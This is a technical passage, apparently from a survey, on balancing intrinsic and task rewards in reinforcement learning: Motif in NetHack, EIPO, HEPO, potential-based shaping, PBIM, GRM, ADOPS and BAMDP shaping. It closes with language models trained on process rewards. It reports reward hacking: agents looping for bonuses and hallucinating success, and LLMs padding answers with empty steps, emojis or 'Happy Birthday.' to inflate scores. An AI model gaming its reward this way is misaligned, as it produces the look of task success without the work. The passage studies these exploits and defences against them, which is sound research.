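- **Repeated captions in the data.** The version based on comparisons failed to learn when the system stored each distinct caption only once. There were about 70,000 of them, so the blank message, which appears constantly during play, rarely came up for comparison. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the reward model then misjudged the most common messages.

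For the version based on comparisons, the make-up of the data thus mattered far more than the intrinsic weight.

### Reducing the intrinsic reward over time

An agent needs the intrinsic reward most before it has found the task reward, so a designer can start with a high intrinsic weight and lower it during training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried this on 61 Atari games with the reward from Random Network Distillation. The weight fell in a straight line from a maximum to a minimum and then stayed there:

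w(i) = w_max − (w_max − w_min)·i/I

Here i is the current training round and I is the round in which the decline ends. The declining weight generally worked better than a constant one.

With a schedule, the designer has to choose three numbers instead of one, before knowing when the agent will find the task reward. If the intrinsic reward fades too early on a sparse task, the agent has almost nothing left to learn from. Some games also require more exploration late in training. In *Carnival*, the agent's score jumped near the end of a run, after an adaptive method began giving the intrinsic reward more importance.

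Decay can fix swamping because the intrinsic reward eventually becomes too small to outweigh the task reward. It helps less against the oracle exploit, because a hallucinated Oracle still receives the full task reward.

### Treating the task as a constraint

Chen and colleagues' adaptive method, called EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), replaces the fixed trade-off with a condition. The agent should earn as much intrinsic reward as it can without doing any worse at the task:

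maximise J_sum(π) subject to J_task(π) = max over all policies of J_task

An agent that collects bonuses in an endless loop violates this condition whenever a better policy for the task exists. Nobody knows the maximum on the right-hand side in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its performance as a moving estimate of that maximum.

The method enforces the condition through a multiplier, a number that acts as an additional task weight and changes during training. If μ is the multiplier, the first policy, called the mixed policy, trains on the reward

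(1 + μ)·r + r_int

where r_int includes any fixed scaling. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the algorithm uses the recorded games to improve the task policy.
2. When the difference between the two policies' objectives stops falling, the roles change. The task policy now plays, and the algorithm uses its games to improve the mixed policy.
3. When this stage also stops bringing improvement, the algorithm estimates how much task reward each policy earns. It raises μ if the mixed policy earns less than the task policy and lowers μ if it earns more.
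4. The cycle starts again with the new μ.

The update in the third step is

μ ← μ − η·[J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy)]

with a small step size η. Chen and colleagues started μ at 0.5 in every game and set η to 0.005. Switching roles in every round hurt performance, probably because neither policy then had enough time to learn. The two policies also have to remain fairly similar, because each learns partly from games that the other played.

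In a small navigation task, the agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a goal at the top of a map. Coloured dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position in every game and so kept producing novelty rewards. An agent trained with a constant weight on the novelty reward was distracted by the dots and did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell for roughly the first half-million steps, which encouraged exploration, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

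#### Results on Atari games

Chen and colleagues measured the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game, counting a tie as half a win. Adding the novelty reward with a constant weight beat the task reward alone with probability 0.49, so it helped about as often as it hurt. EIPO beat the task reward alone with probability 0.65 and beat the decaying weight with probability 0.59.

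The average scores for individual games vary widely:

| Game | Task reward only | Constant weight | Constant weight, rescaled task reward | Decaying weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
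| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

The fourth column comes from a version that divides the task reward by a running measure of its spread. EIPO and the decaying weight also use this rescaling, so comparing them with the plain constant weight includes its effect. In *James Bond*, rescaling alone accounts for most of the recovery from 3,972 points. In *Gopher*, it greatly lowered the score, and EIPO scored below the task reward alone. Rescaling a reward can therefore matter as much as changing the method that balances it. Rescaling made little difference in *Star Gunner*, so EIPO's advantage there is harder to attribute to it.

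EIPO outperformed a constant weight even when Chen and colleagues tuned that weight for each game. They tried five weights on each of six games, from values that made the novelty reward negligible to values that made it dominant. The weight that made the novelty and task rewards about equal in size was 388 in *Enduro*, 23 in *James Bond* and 5 in *Venture*. Making the two rewards equal helped in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*.

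EIPO needs a second policy, more settings and a rule for switching between stages, and its benefits depend on the quality of the intrinsic reward. The gains were less consistent with ICM, a different curiosity reward. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM rewarded dying, and EIPO only reduced the damage. In *Enduro*, EIPO couldn't suppress the harmful reward enough. This may be because the formula always gives the intrinsic reward a weight of 1, and the multiplier can only make the task reward larger by comparison.

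#### A different reference policy

Researchers from the same laboratory later proposed a simpler variant. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, compare the agent with a policy trained only on the added reward. The agent has to do at least as well at the task as this policy:

maximise J_task(π) + J_added(π) subject to J_task(π) ≥ J_task(π_added)

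They chose this reference because a policy trained on a sparse task reward is often very weak and so easy to match. Their method, HEPO, also has no separate stages. In each round, each policy plays half of the games and learns from all of them, and then the algorithm adjusts the multiplier.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on simulated robot tasks with added rewards written by people. With the benchmarks' carefully designed rewards, it outperformed standard PPO. They also asked people without expertise to write reward functions. PPO often failed with these, but HEPO still reached expert-level task performance.

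The choice of reference would matter for Motif. On the score task, the intrinsic-only agent outscored the task-only agent, so HEPO would set the higher standard. On the original oracle task, both agents failed, so either reference would start at zero and any agent would satisfy the condition. The intrinsic reward could then at least guide the early search without restriction. Chen and colleagues tested novelty rewards and Lee and colleagues tested hand-written ones, so neither result shows how well a constraint works with a language model's judgments.

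#### Constraints on a faulty reward

A constraint on the task reward can't prevent the oracle exploit, because the agent satisfies it by hallucinating. EIPO could reinforce the exploit. Its task policy learns from the mixed policy's games, so once one policy has learned to hallucinate, the other can too. If the task policy then succeeded in 30 per cent of games by hallucinating, a mixed policy that found the real Oracle in 10 per cent would violate the constraint, and the multiplier would rise until the agent stopped looking for the real Oracle or found it much more often.

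In language model training, *ICPO* (2025) caps an intrinsic reward in proportion to a reward that a program can verify, and *IR³* (2026) raises a penalty when the estimated reward from hacking exceeds a ceiling. A cap like ICPO's would not suit the oracle task because the task reward is zero until the first success, so the cap would withhold the intrinsic reward until then.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that what a constraint guarantees depends on the quantity it actually controls, and that a hard rule can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty can. In the repaired oracle task, for example, an extra condition removes the reward for the exploit at every setting of the weights.

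## Potential-based shaping and why language-model rewards lack its guarantee

Schedules and constraints limit how much an added reward counts. Potential-based shaping instead restricts the added reward to a form that can't change which policy is best, whatever its weight. Motif's reward doesn't have this form.

### The theorem and its proof

Reward shaping means adding a reward to guide an agent's learning. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to Skinner's work in 1938 on leading animals to complex behaviour through simple steps. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two early failures with computers. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles, and a football robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated.

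Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward. The safe form is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ is a function that gives every state a number, and the designer can choose it freely. A sensible choice is high where the agent's prospects are good, so the agent earns a reward for improving its position and pays for worsening it. The theorem says that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

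To prove it, add up F over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, discounting later steps as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every potential except the first and last cancels in the same way, making this a telescoping sum.

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the game has already begun there. The other remaining term, γ^N·Φ(s_N), shrinks to nothing in an endless game if the potentials are bounded. In a game that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Then every policy π satisfies

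J_shaped(π) = J_task(π) − Φ(s₀)

with an average over starting states if there are several. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return doesn't change which return is highest.

Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies and the gaps between them. *Reward Shaping* points out that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the task. The task reward and the shaped reward form one of the rare pairs that Skalse and colleagues call unhackable. In theory, the mixing weight α₁ doesn't matter either, because multiplying F by α₁ is the same as using the potential α₁Φ.

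Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to be safe. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who have certain kinds of knowledge about the environment. A reward of a different form may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to show this separately.

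### A door that opens and closes

Suppose an agent is in a room with a closed door. It can open and close the door any number of times. Whether the door is open or closed, the agent can reach a goal in one step, which earns a reward of 4 and ends the game. The designer thinks open doors are useful and adds a bonus of 1 each time the agent opens the door. The discount factor is 0.9.

Opening the door on every second step earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. This is more than the goal is worth, so the best policy is to keep opening and closing the door forever.

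The designer can write the same hint as a potential by setting Φ to 1 when the door is open and to 0 when it is closed or the game is over. Opening the door now earns 0.9·1 − 0 = 0.9, and closing it earns 0.9·0 − 1 = −1. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and exactly cancels the gain.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With a bonus of 1 per opening | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
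| Go straight to the goal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Open the door, then go to the goal | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Open the door and wait forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open and close the door forever | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |

The last column matches the first because the starting state has a potential of 0.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the room also has an exit that ends the game with no task reward, and the designer gives it a potential of 5. Leaving at once then earns 0.9·5 = 4.5, so the agent prefers the exit to the goal. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) write in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the original theorem covered only endless games and those with a single final state. Grześ added the rule for other games in 2017.

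### Where Motif's reward departs from the theorem

The proof implies that every complete game from the same starting state must earn the same discounted total of a potential-based reward. The door bonus fails this test, since waiting earns 0 and looping earns 5.3. Motif's reward also fails, since an agent that dies after a few blank screens earns almost no intrinsic reward, while one that opens doors and kills newts earns much more.

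One reason is that Motif rewards an observation regardless of what came before it. If "The door opens." has a normalised score of 2, it adds 0.2 to the agent's reward the first time it appears, whether the agent's previous position was good or bad. A potential-based reward would subtract the value of that previous position.

The threshold also removes the penalty for setbacks, which potential-based shaping needs for its guarantee. Nothing that happens later cancels a reward, not even the end of the game, so the agent keeps all of it, like the cyclist who was not penalized for riding away from the goal.

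The episodic count makes the reward depend on history, so the same door message earns less the second time, even if the dungeon looks identical. No function of the current state alone can produce this difference. But the proof holds for any sequence of potentials determined by past events, so a designer could include the counts in Φ, and the count alone wouldn't break the guarantee.

The count would prevent the loop in the door example, but it gives no general guarantee, because an agent could look for new messages without doing the task.

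### Using the language model's score as the potential

Klissarov and colleagues say that their reward is conceptually close to a value function, which gives the future reward an agent can expect from each state. They mean that the agent receives it for events likely to lead to later discoveries, such as opening a door, which shortens the wait between a useful action and its reward.

The remark suggests a different use for the score, because the value function of the best policy, V*, is the ideal potential. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward for an action is

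r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

On average, this is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the door example, V* is 4 whether the door is open or closed. Going to the goal earns 4 + 0 − 4 = 0, while opening the door earns 0 + 3.6 − 4 = −0.4. The agent can pick the best action from the immediate reward alone. Ng and colleagues proposed this potential and found that it sped up learning in a small grid world.

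If Motif's score took the place of V*, the intrinsic reward would be γ·r_φ(o′) − r_φ(o), and some of the problems from earlier sections would disappear. The score's arbitrary zero point would no longer matter, since adding a constant to every potential except the final zero lowers every policy's return by the same amount. "It's a wall." would still score too high, but the agent would gain nothing from it in the long run.

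A potential has to describe the situation that events leave behind, but Motif's annotator judges the events themselves, and NetHack's messages about them disappear. Suppose "The door opens." scores 2 and the next screen is blank, with a score of 0. At γ = 0.999, the agent earns 1.998 for the message and loses 2 on the next step, although the door is still open. A true value function would stay high for as long as the door remained useful.

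A designer could instead ask the language model to judge a description of the whole situation, including the dungeon level, the hero's health and the contents of the pack. Alternatively, the designer could let the potential accumulate as good messages appear and reset it to zero when the game ends. This second option closely resembles a conversion that Forbes and colleagues developed for intrinsic rewards in general.

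### Taking the reward back at the end

The conversion, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), starts from the observation that almost any reward is already a difference of potentials. Let F_t be the intrinsic reward at step t, and U_t the discounted total of all intrinsic reward from step t to the end of the game. Then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), which is the required form with Φ_t = −U_t. Only the end of the game breaks the pattern. Forbes and colleagues therefore leave the reward unchanged until the last step and then take everything back:

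F′_t = F_t for every step before the last

F′_(N−1) = −[F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

The agent now receives intrinsic reward when it does something promising and loses it at the end, with the deduction scaled up to offset the discounting exactly. In the door example, an agent that opens the door, closes it, opens it again and then goes to the goal receives bonuses of 1, 0 and 1 on the first three steps. On the fourth step it loses 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9, or about 2.48. Discounted to the start of the game, the bonuses and the deduction are both worth 1.81.

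At any point in the game, the amount of intrinsic reward still to be subtracted depends only on what the agent has already done. A later subtraction cancels each new bonus, so new bonuses can't affect which action is best. The proof assumes only that the intrinsic reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions. Motif's reward satisfies this assumption because the message and its count are both known when the agent receives the reward.

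In the plain version, if the intrinsic reward is usually positive, the agent collects small gains throughout the game and a large loss at the end, so it may learn at first that late stages are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the running average of the intrinsic reward at each step. This makes the expected reward zero throughout the game, including at the end.

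#### Choosing when to repay

The same paper introduces a more general method, generalised reward matching (GRM), in which repayment can come at any time. A matching function m_(t,i) gives the share of the reward from step i that the agent repays at step t:

F′_t = F_t − Σ m_(t,i)·F_i/γ^(t−i), summed over i = 0, …, t

Each reward must be subtracted exactly once in total, and never before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that this formula covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies.

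In the experiments, each intrinsic reward was subtracted, adjusted for discounting, after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the game if that came first. With D = 0, the intrinsic reward cancels out, and with a very long delay, the method becomes PBIM. With D = 1, the reward is F_t − F_(t−1)/γ. Using Motif's score directly as the potential would give the same formula up to a constant factor, so the results for D = 1 hint at how that might work.

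#### Results in small environments

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on DoorKey 8×8, the key-and-door grid world that Wang and colleagues also used. Success earned a reward of 1. The intrinsic reward was α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current square during the game, counted separately with and without the key.

Because the game ends on success, such a bonus can reward delay. At γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, waiting one step next to the goal reduces the discounted task reward by 0.005, but the bonus on a square visited once is 0.0125, so waiting increases the total return. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, waiting never increases the total return.

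The table shows the average number of steps per game after training, where fewer is better. An agent that never reached the goal would use all 640 steps.

| Intrinsic reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Unconverted | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
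| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

Where the agent could gain by waiting, the unconverted bonus led to games of about 60 steps, and most of the converted bonuses shortened them to fewer than 40. They also sped up training. In the last column, training a reliable agent took 6.07 million steps with the unconverted bonus and 1.19 million with normalised GRM at a delay of 10.

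But three of the converted runs failed completely in settings where the unconverted bonus worked, so preserving the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will find it. The reported spread comes from 16 copies of the game running in parallel within a training run, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between repeated runs. Chance may explain some of the differences between neighbouring rows.

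A second experiment tested whether a useless intrinsic reward would do harm, using a cliff-walking task simple enough for the agent to learn without help. With no intrinsic reward, the agent found the best route, which takes 13 moves, after about 500 games. With an unconverted novelty reward, it needed about 4,000 games to reach similar returns. With the normalised conversions, it learned almost as quickly as with no intrinsic reward.

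### Why repayment fails in long games

Games of DoorKey last a few dozen steps, and NetHack games can last thousands. The interest on the loan grows exponentially with the delay, as these repayments for a bonus of 1 show:

| Steps until repayment | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | About 23,000 | 2.72 |
| 5,000 | More than 10²¹ | 149 |

This is mathematically harmless because discounting shrinks each repayment back to 1. But the training algorithm has to process the undiscounted repayment when the game ends. Even at γ = 0.999, a door message worth 0.2 at the start of a 5,000-step NetHack game would require subtracting about 30 from the agent's reward at the end.

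In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they tried the conversions on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with Random Network Distillation as the intrinsic reward. With PBIM, the agent's choices soon became almost fixed and it never earned task reward, though the researchers ran each version only once. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but over ten runs it still did significantly worse than the unconverted novelty reward.

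The failure of both methods suggests a tradeoff in how long to wait before subtracting the added reward. A potential-based reward can't raise the agent's total, so it helps only until the agent learns that the reward will later be subtracted. A long delay keeps the reward useful for longer but makes the subtracted amount enormous, while a short delay keeps the amount small but the agent soon learns to ignore the reward. In a game that requires long exploration, no delay may be suitable.

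The researchers also tried policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), an earlier method that lowers the weight on the intrinsic reward linearly to zero. This preserves the optimal policies because the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. They set the weight to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. It apparently still needed the novelty reward to perform well.

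#### Correcting only the misleading part

ADOPS lets the agent keep some of the intrinsic reward permanently. Under the theorem, every policy has the same intrinsic total, but this is stricter than necessary, because the best policy for the task stays best as long as no other policy gains enough intrinsic reward to overtake it.

ADOPS uses separate estimates of the future task reward (V_E) and future intrinsic reward (V_I) from the current state, and of the task return after a particular action (Q_E). It first calculates

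Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

and then adds a correction to the intrinsic reward F:

- If the action is worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour (Q_E < V_E), the correction is Ω − ε when this is negative, and zero otherwise. This lowers the reward until the action looks slightly worse in total as well. Here ε is a tiny positive number.
- If the action is at least as good for the task, the correction is Ω when this is positive, and zero otherwise. This raises the reward of a good action that would otherwise lose out.

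In the door example, the best policy gives a V_E of 4 and a Q_E of 3.6 for opening the door. The estimates of future intrinsic reward are zero because the best policy goes straight to the goal. With the original bonus of 1, Ω is 4 − 3.6 − 1 = −0.6, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.4. Opening the door and then going to the goal is now worth just under 4, and opening and closing it forever is worth about 2.1. Going straight to the goal remains the best choice, but a detour through the door lowers the agent's return by almost nothing. With the potential, the same detour lowers it by 0.4.

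In practice, the agent has to learn these estimates while it trains, and they are poor at first, so Forbes and colleagues tested a variant that phases in the correction. All versions of ADOPS beat PBIM, GRM and PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The phased-in variant also beat the unconverted novelty reward, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038, 20 runs each).

This result covers one game and one kind of intrinsic reward. On a task like finding the Oracle, the agent receives no task reward until its first success, so the estimates of task reward would be close to zero for every action and the correction would depend mostly on noise. Phasing in the correction late would help only if the agent had succeeded by then.

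### Potentials that include what the agent has learned

Another drawback of cancelling all the intrinsic reward at the end of each game is that the agent gets no net intrinsic reward for learning things that are still useful in the next game, such as what a key does. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) makes this objection to PBIM and proposes potentials that last for the whole of training.

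Their framework treats learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. Its state combines the agent's physical situation s with the full history h of what it has observed. The value of such a state has two parts:

- The value of opportunity is the return that an ideal learner could expect from situation s with only its initial knowledge. It is higher close to a known goal.
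- The value of information is the extra return it can expect because of what it has learned since. Exploring an empty part of a maze has such value, since it narrows the search.

An intrinsic reward helps if it follows these values and misleads the agent if it doesn't. A television that shows random pictures never becomes predictable, so a reward for surprise can keep an agent watching it, although the pictures contain no useful information.

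The safe form is the same as before, with a potential that depends on the history:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about it. The first is about meta-learning, in which training searches for a good learning method instead of a good policy for one environment. Potential-based rewards of this form never change which learning method is best, and no other form has this property in general.

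They tested it with two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in random order, and a budget of ten pulls. The potential was the number of pulls on the first machine to pay out. Training found the best strategy sooner with this potential. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, the agent stayed with the first machine that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

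The second result covers ordinary reinforcement learning and also requires that the potential φ have an upper limit and never fall during training. The sum over a game again telescopes, so only the potential at the end matters. Since φ never falls and has a limit, for any chosen ε > 0 there is a point in training when φ has less than ε left to gain. From then on, the best policy for the shaped reward earns a task reward within ε of the best possible. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and until then the intrinsic reward can still mislead the agent.

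#### The car in the valley

The clearest comparison comes from Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. It can't drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Every step costs 1 point until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO and compared three uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

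| Use of the distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Directly as a reward | The agent learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the added reward |
| As a classic potential | The best policy stayed the same, but the agent learned no faster |
| Furthest distance so far in training, as a potential | The agent reached the goal sooner, without exploiting the added reward |

They suggest that the classic potential failed because the car has to roll back repeatedly, losing the reward it has just earned each time. Motif's score would cause the same problem if it were the potential, because NetHack's messages disappear. The furthest distance reached so far never falls, so the agent isn't penalised for rolling back. The researchers smoothed this record over time because the car sometimes sets one by luck long before it can repeat it.

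#### What this would mean for Motif

Motif's reward is closer to this form than to the classic one. If we ignore discounting, each intrinsic reward is the change in a running total. That total never falls much during a game, and the episodic count limits how much any one message can add to it. Motif's reward fails the conditions because the counts reset with every new game, so the agent can earn the same rewards again.

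A count that continued throughout training would come close to meeting the theorem's conditions if the number of different messages is limited. But the reward for opening a door would then be almost used up after a few games. An agent that trains for two billion steps would lose its guidance near the start, long before it could find the Oracle. Motif's reward is useful partly because the agent can earn it again in every game, but the theorem doesn't cover it for the same reason.

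Some intrinsic rewards don't fit the condition that the potential must never fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting such a reward into two parts. For a curiosity reward, one part would be a classic potential that is high in unfamiliar places, and the other would record the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached so far. The designer must work out the split by hand for each reward.

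### Limits of the guarantee

All these results compare policies by their returns, so they don't predict which policy an agent will have learned when training stops. The classic form also preserves the differences in return between policies, which makes this limitation less important for an agent that comes close to the optimum. It matters a great deal when the agent is still far away. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent earned nothing even though PBIM preserved the optimal policy.

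A potential also can't supply knowledge that its designer lacks. *Reward Shaping* cites Wiewiora's 2003 result that an agent can gain the same advantages without any added reward by using the potential as its starting estimate of future reward. A potential-based reward is therefore equivalent to a first guess that experience will correct. If the guess comes from a language model that misreads a message, the agent loses some time but still learns the same best policy.

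The most important limit concerns the task reward itself. The theorem protects the reward as coded, including any mistakes in it. For a policy h that hallucinates the Oracle and a policy t that travels to her, any classic potential gives

J_shaped(h) − J_shaped(t) = J_task(h) − J_task(t)

In the earlier example, hallucinating led by 100 points on the task reward. Potential-based shaping would keep that lead at exactly 100 for every potential and mixing weight.

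In this respect, a potential-based reward would be less helpful than Motif's, which could in principle make the agent favour travelling. A potential-based reward prevents the language model's preferences from overriding the task reward, even where they are the better guide. A potential that rises with dungeon depth might still lead the agent to the stairs before it meets a yellow mold. But if the agent later discovered the hallucination, continued training would favour whichever route succeeded more often, until someone corrected the success check.

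## The same problem when language models are trained on summed rewards

Klissarov and colleagues wrote that misalignment by composition "may appear" in chat agents, but they didn't train one. Other researchers have since trained language models on sums of rewards, and some of these models learned to exploit the sum. These cases fully support the suggestion only if each reward leads to good behaviour when a model trains on it alone.

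*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and each action as adding one token (a word or part of a word). The model usually receives a reward only at the end, and the discount factor γ is commonly 1. Without discounting, only the length limit restricts the total reward a model can get by repeating itself.

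### Process rewards added to a reward for the right answer

In mathematics, the task reward can come from a program that checks whether a model's final answer matches the known result. This reward gives no information about the steps before the answer. A process reward model, which has the same role as Motif's reward model, is a network that scores each step of the reasoning.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added the two rewards:

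total = α·[r_process(step 1) + … + r_process(step K)] + reward for a correct answer

Each process score lies between 0 and 1. In their experiments, α was 1 and a correct answer earned a reward of 5. They trained with PPO, the algorithm also used for Motif, and penalized the model for drifting too far from the original model.

One of their models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, soon learned to write many empty steps. When the researchers asked it for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, but it never worked out the pattern. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and still earned between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The whole solution earned 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

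This is swamping, and it happens easily with these weights because six empty steps at 0.9 points each earn 5.4 points, more than the 5 points for solving the problem.

The high scores may come from how the researchers labelled the training data. They had a larger model finish each partial solution eight times, and counted a step as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. An empty step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it counts as correct.

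#### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues propose two corrections, which they call Clip and Delta. Clip replaces each score with

min(r_process − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. No step can earn a positive reward, so extra steps can't raise the total. Motif's threshold does the reverse, since it keeps the rewards for good messages and removes the penalties for bad ones.

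Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Suppose a solution has five steps and the first four score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The first three steps earn 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01, 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01 and 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02.
2. The fourth step keeps its full score of 0.94.
3. The last step earns no process reward, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it.
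4. The total is 0.98, which is exactly the first step's score.

The rewards cancel in the same way from any later step. From the third step onwards, the solution earns 0.02 + 0.94 = 0.96, which is the third step's own score. Training therefore credits each step for its own quality and for the final answer, but not for the number of steps that follow.

The sum telescopes as in potential-based shaping, but it lacks that method's guarantee because the score of one step remains after the other terms cancel. The model writes that step itself, so two solutions can still earn different totals. The difference is at most 1, and a correct answer is worth 5, so a better-looking step can make up for a loss of at most 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

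The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the first column of results, the model always picks the most likely token, and in the second it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus process reward, after 1 pass through the data | 11.16 | 14.68 |
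| Plus normalised process reward, after 2 passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus normalised process reward, after 5 passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus process reward with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus process reward with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus process reward with Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The raw process reward made the model worse than it was before training. Normalising the scores only delayed the decline. The researchers also tried a learned reward for the whole solution, which a model can collect only once. This made practically no difference, and the model solved 30.57 per cent of problems.

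They tested more familiar remedies by padding made-up solutions with nonsense or repeated steps. When they subtracted a fixed penalty per step, or divided the process reward by the number of steps, some padded versions could still get a higher reward than the original.

Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but the corrected process reward added little to accuracy. Six models were trained with both corrections and tested on MATH by always picking the most likely next token. Their accuracy ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower to 0.9 points higher than with the correct-answer reward alone. Unlike the NetHack agent, these models could already earn the task reward before training, so they had less need of a second reward.

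### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Gao and colleagues don't report a model trained on the process reward alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the combination caused the exploit. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Stop Summation*, training models on process rewards alone, on a reward of 1 for a correct answer alone, and on both together. The combined version used known answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 problems, so most of its training signal came from the process reward.

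The process reward model learned from steps that people labelled right or wrong. It gave high scores to remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to mistaken calculations. Training the language model on the sum of these scores taught it to write such remarks and leave out the solution.

The exploit appeared both with and without the correct-answer reward. Performance collapsed at training step 25 in both versions, and by step 80 the models averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 per cent before training. The exploit doesn't fit the definition of misalignment by composition, because the process reward alone was enough to cause it.

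#### How the minimum works

Cheng and colleagues judge a solution by its worst step. Their method assigns credit as follows:

1. The process reward model scores every step.
2. The algorithm finds the step with the lowest score.
3. That step and all earlier ones receive the lowest score as their return, since the earlier steps led up to the mistake.
4. Later steps receive a return of zero.

Suppose three steps score 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.0 and their minimum is −0.5. If the model adds ten empty steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 10.0, but the minimum stays at −0.5.

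To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers approximate the minimum by reweighting the scores:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the −0.5 in the example gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, so the ordinary sum of the new scores is almost exactly the minimum.

#### What remained exploitable

Training on the minimum alone worked until about step 270, when the model began to produce replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score whether or not a solution follows. A reply with no mathematics also has no bad step to lower the minimum. The researchers saw this in every run that used only process rewards.

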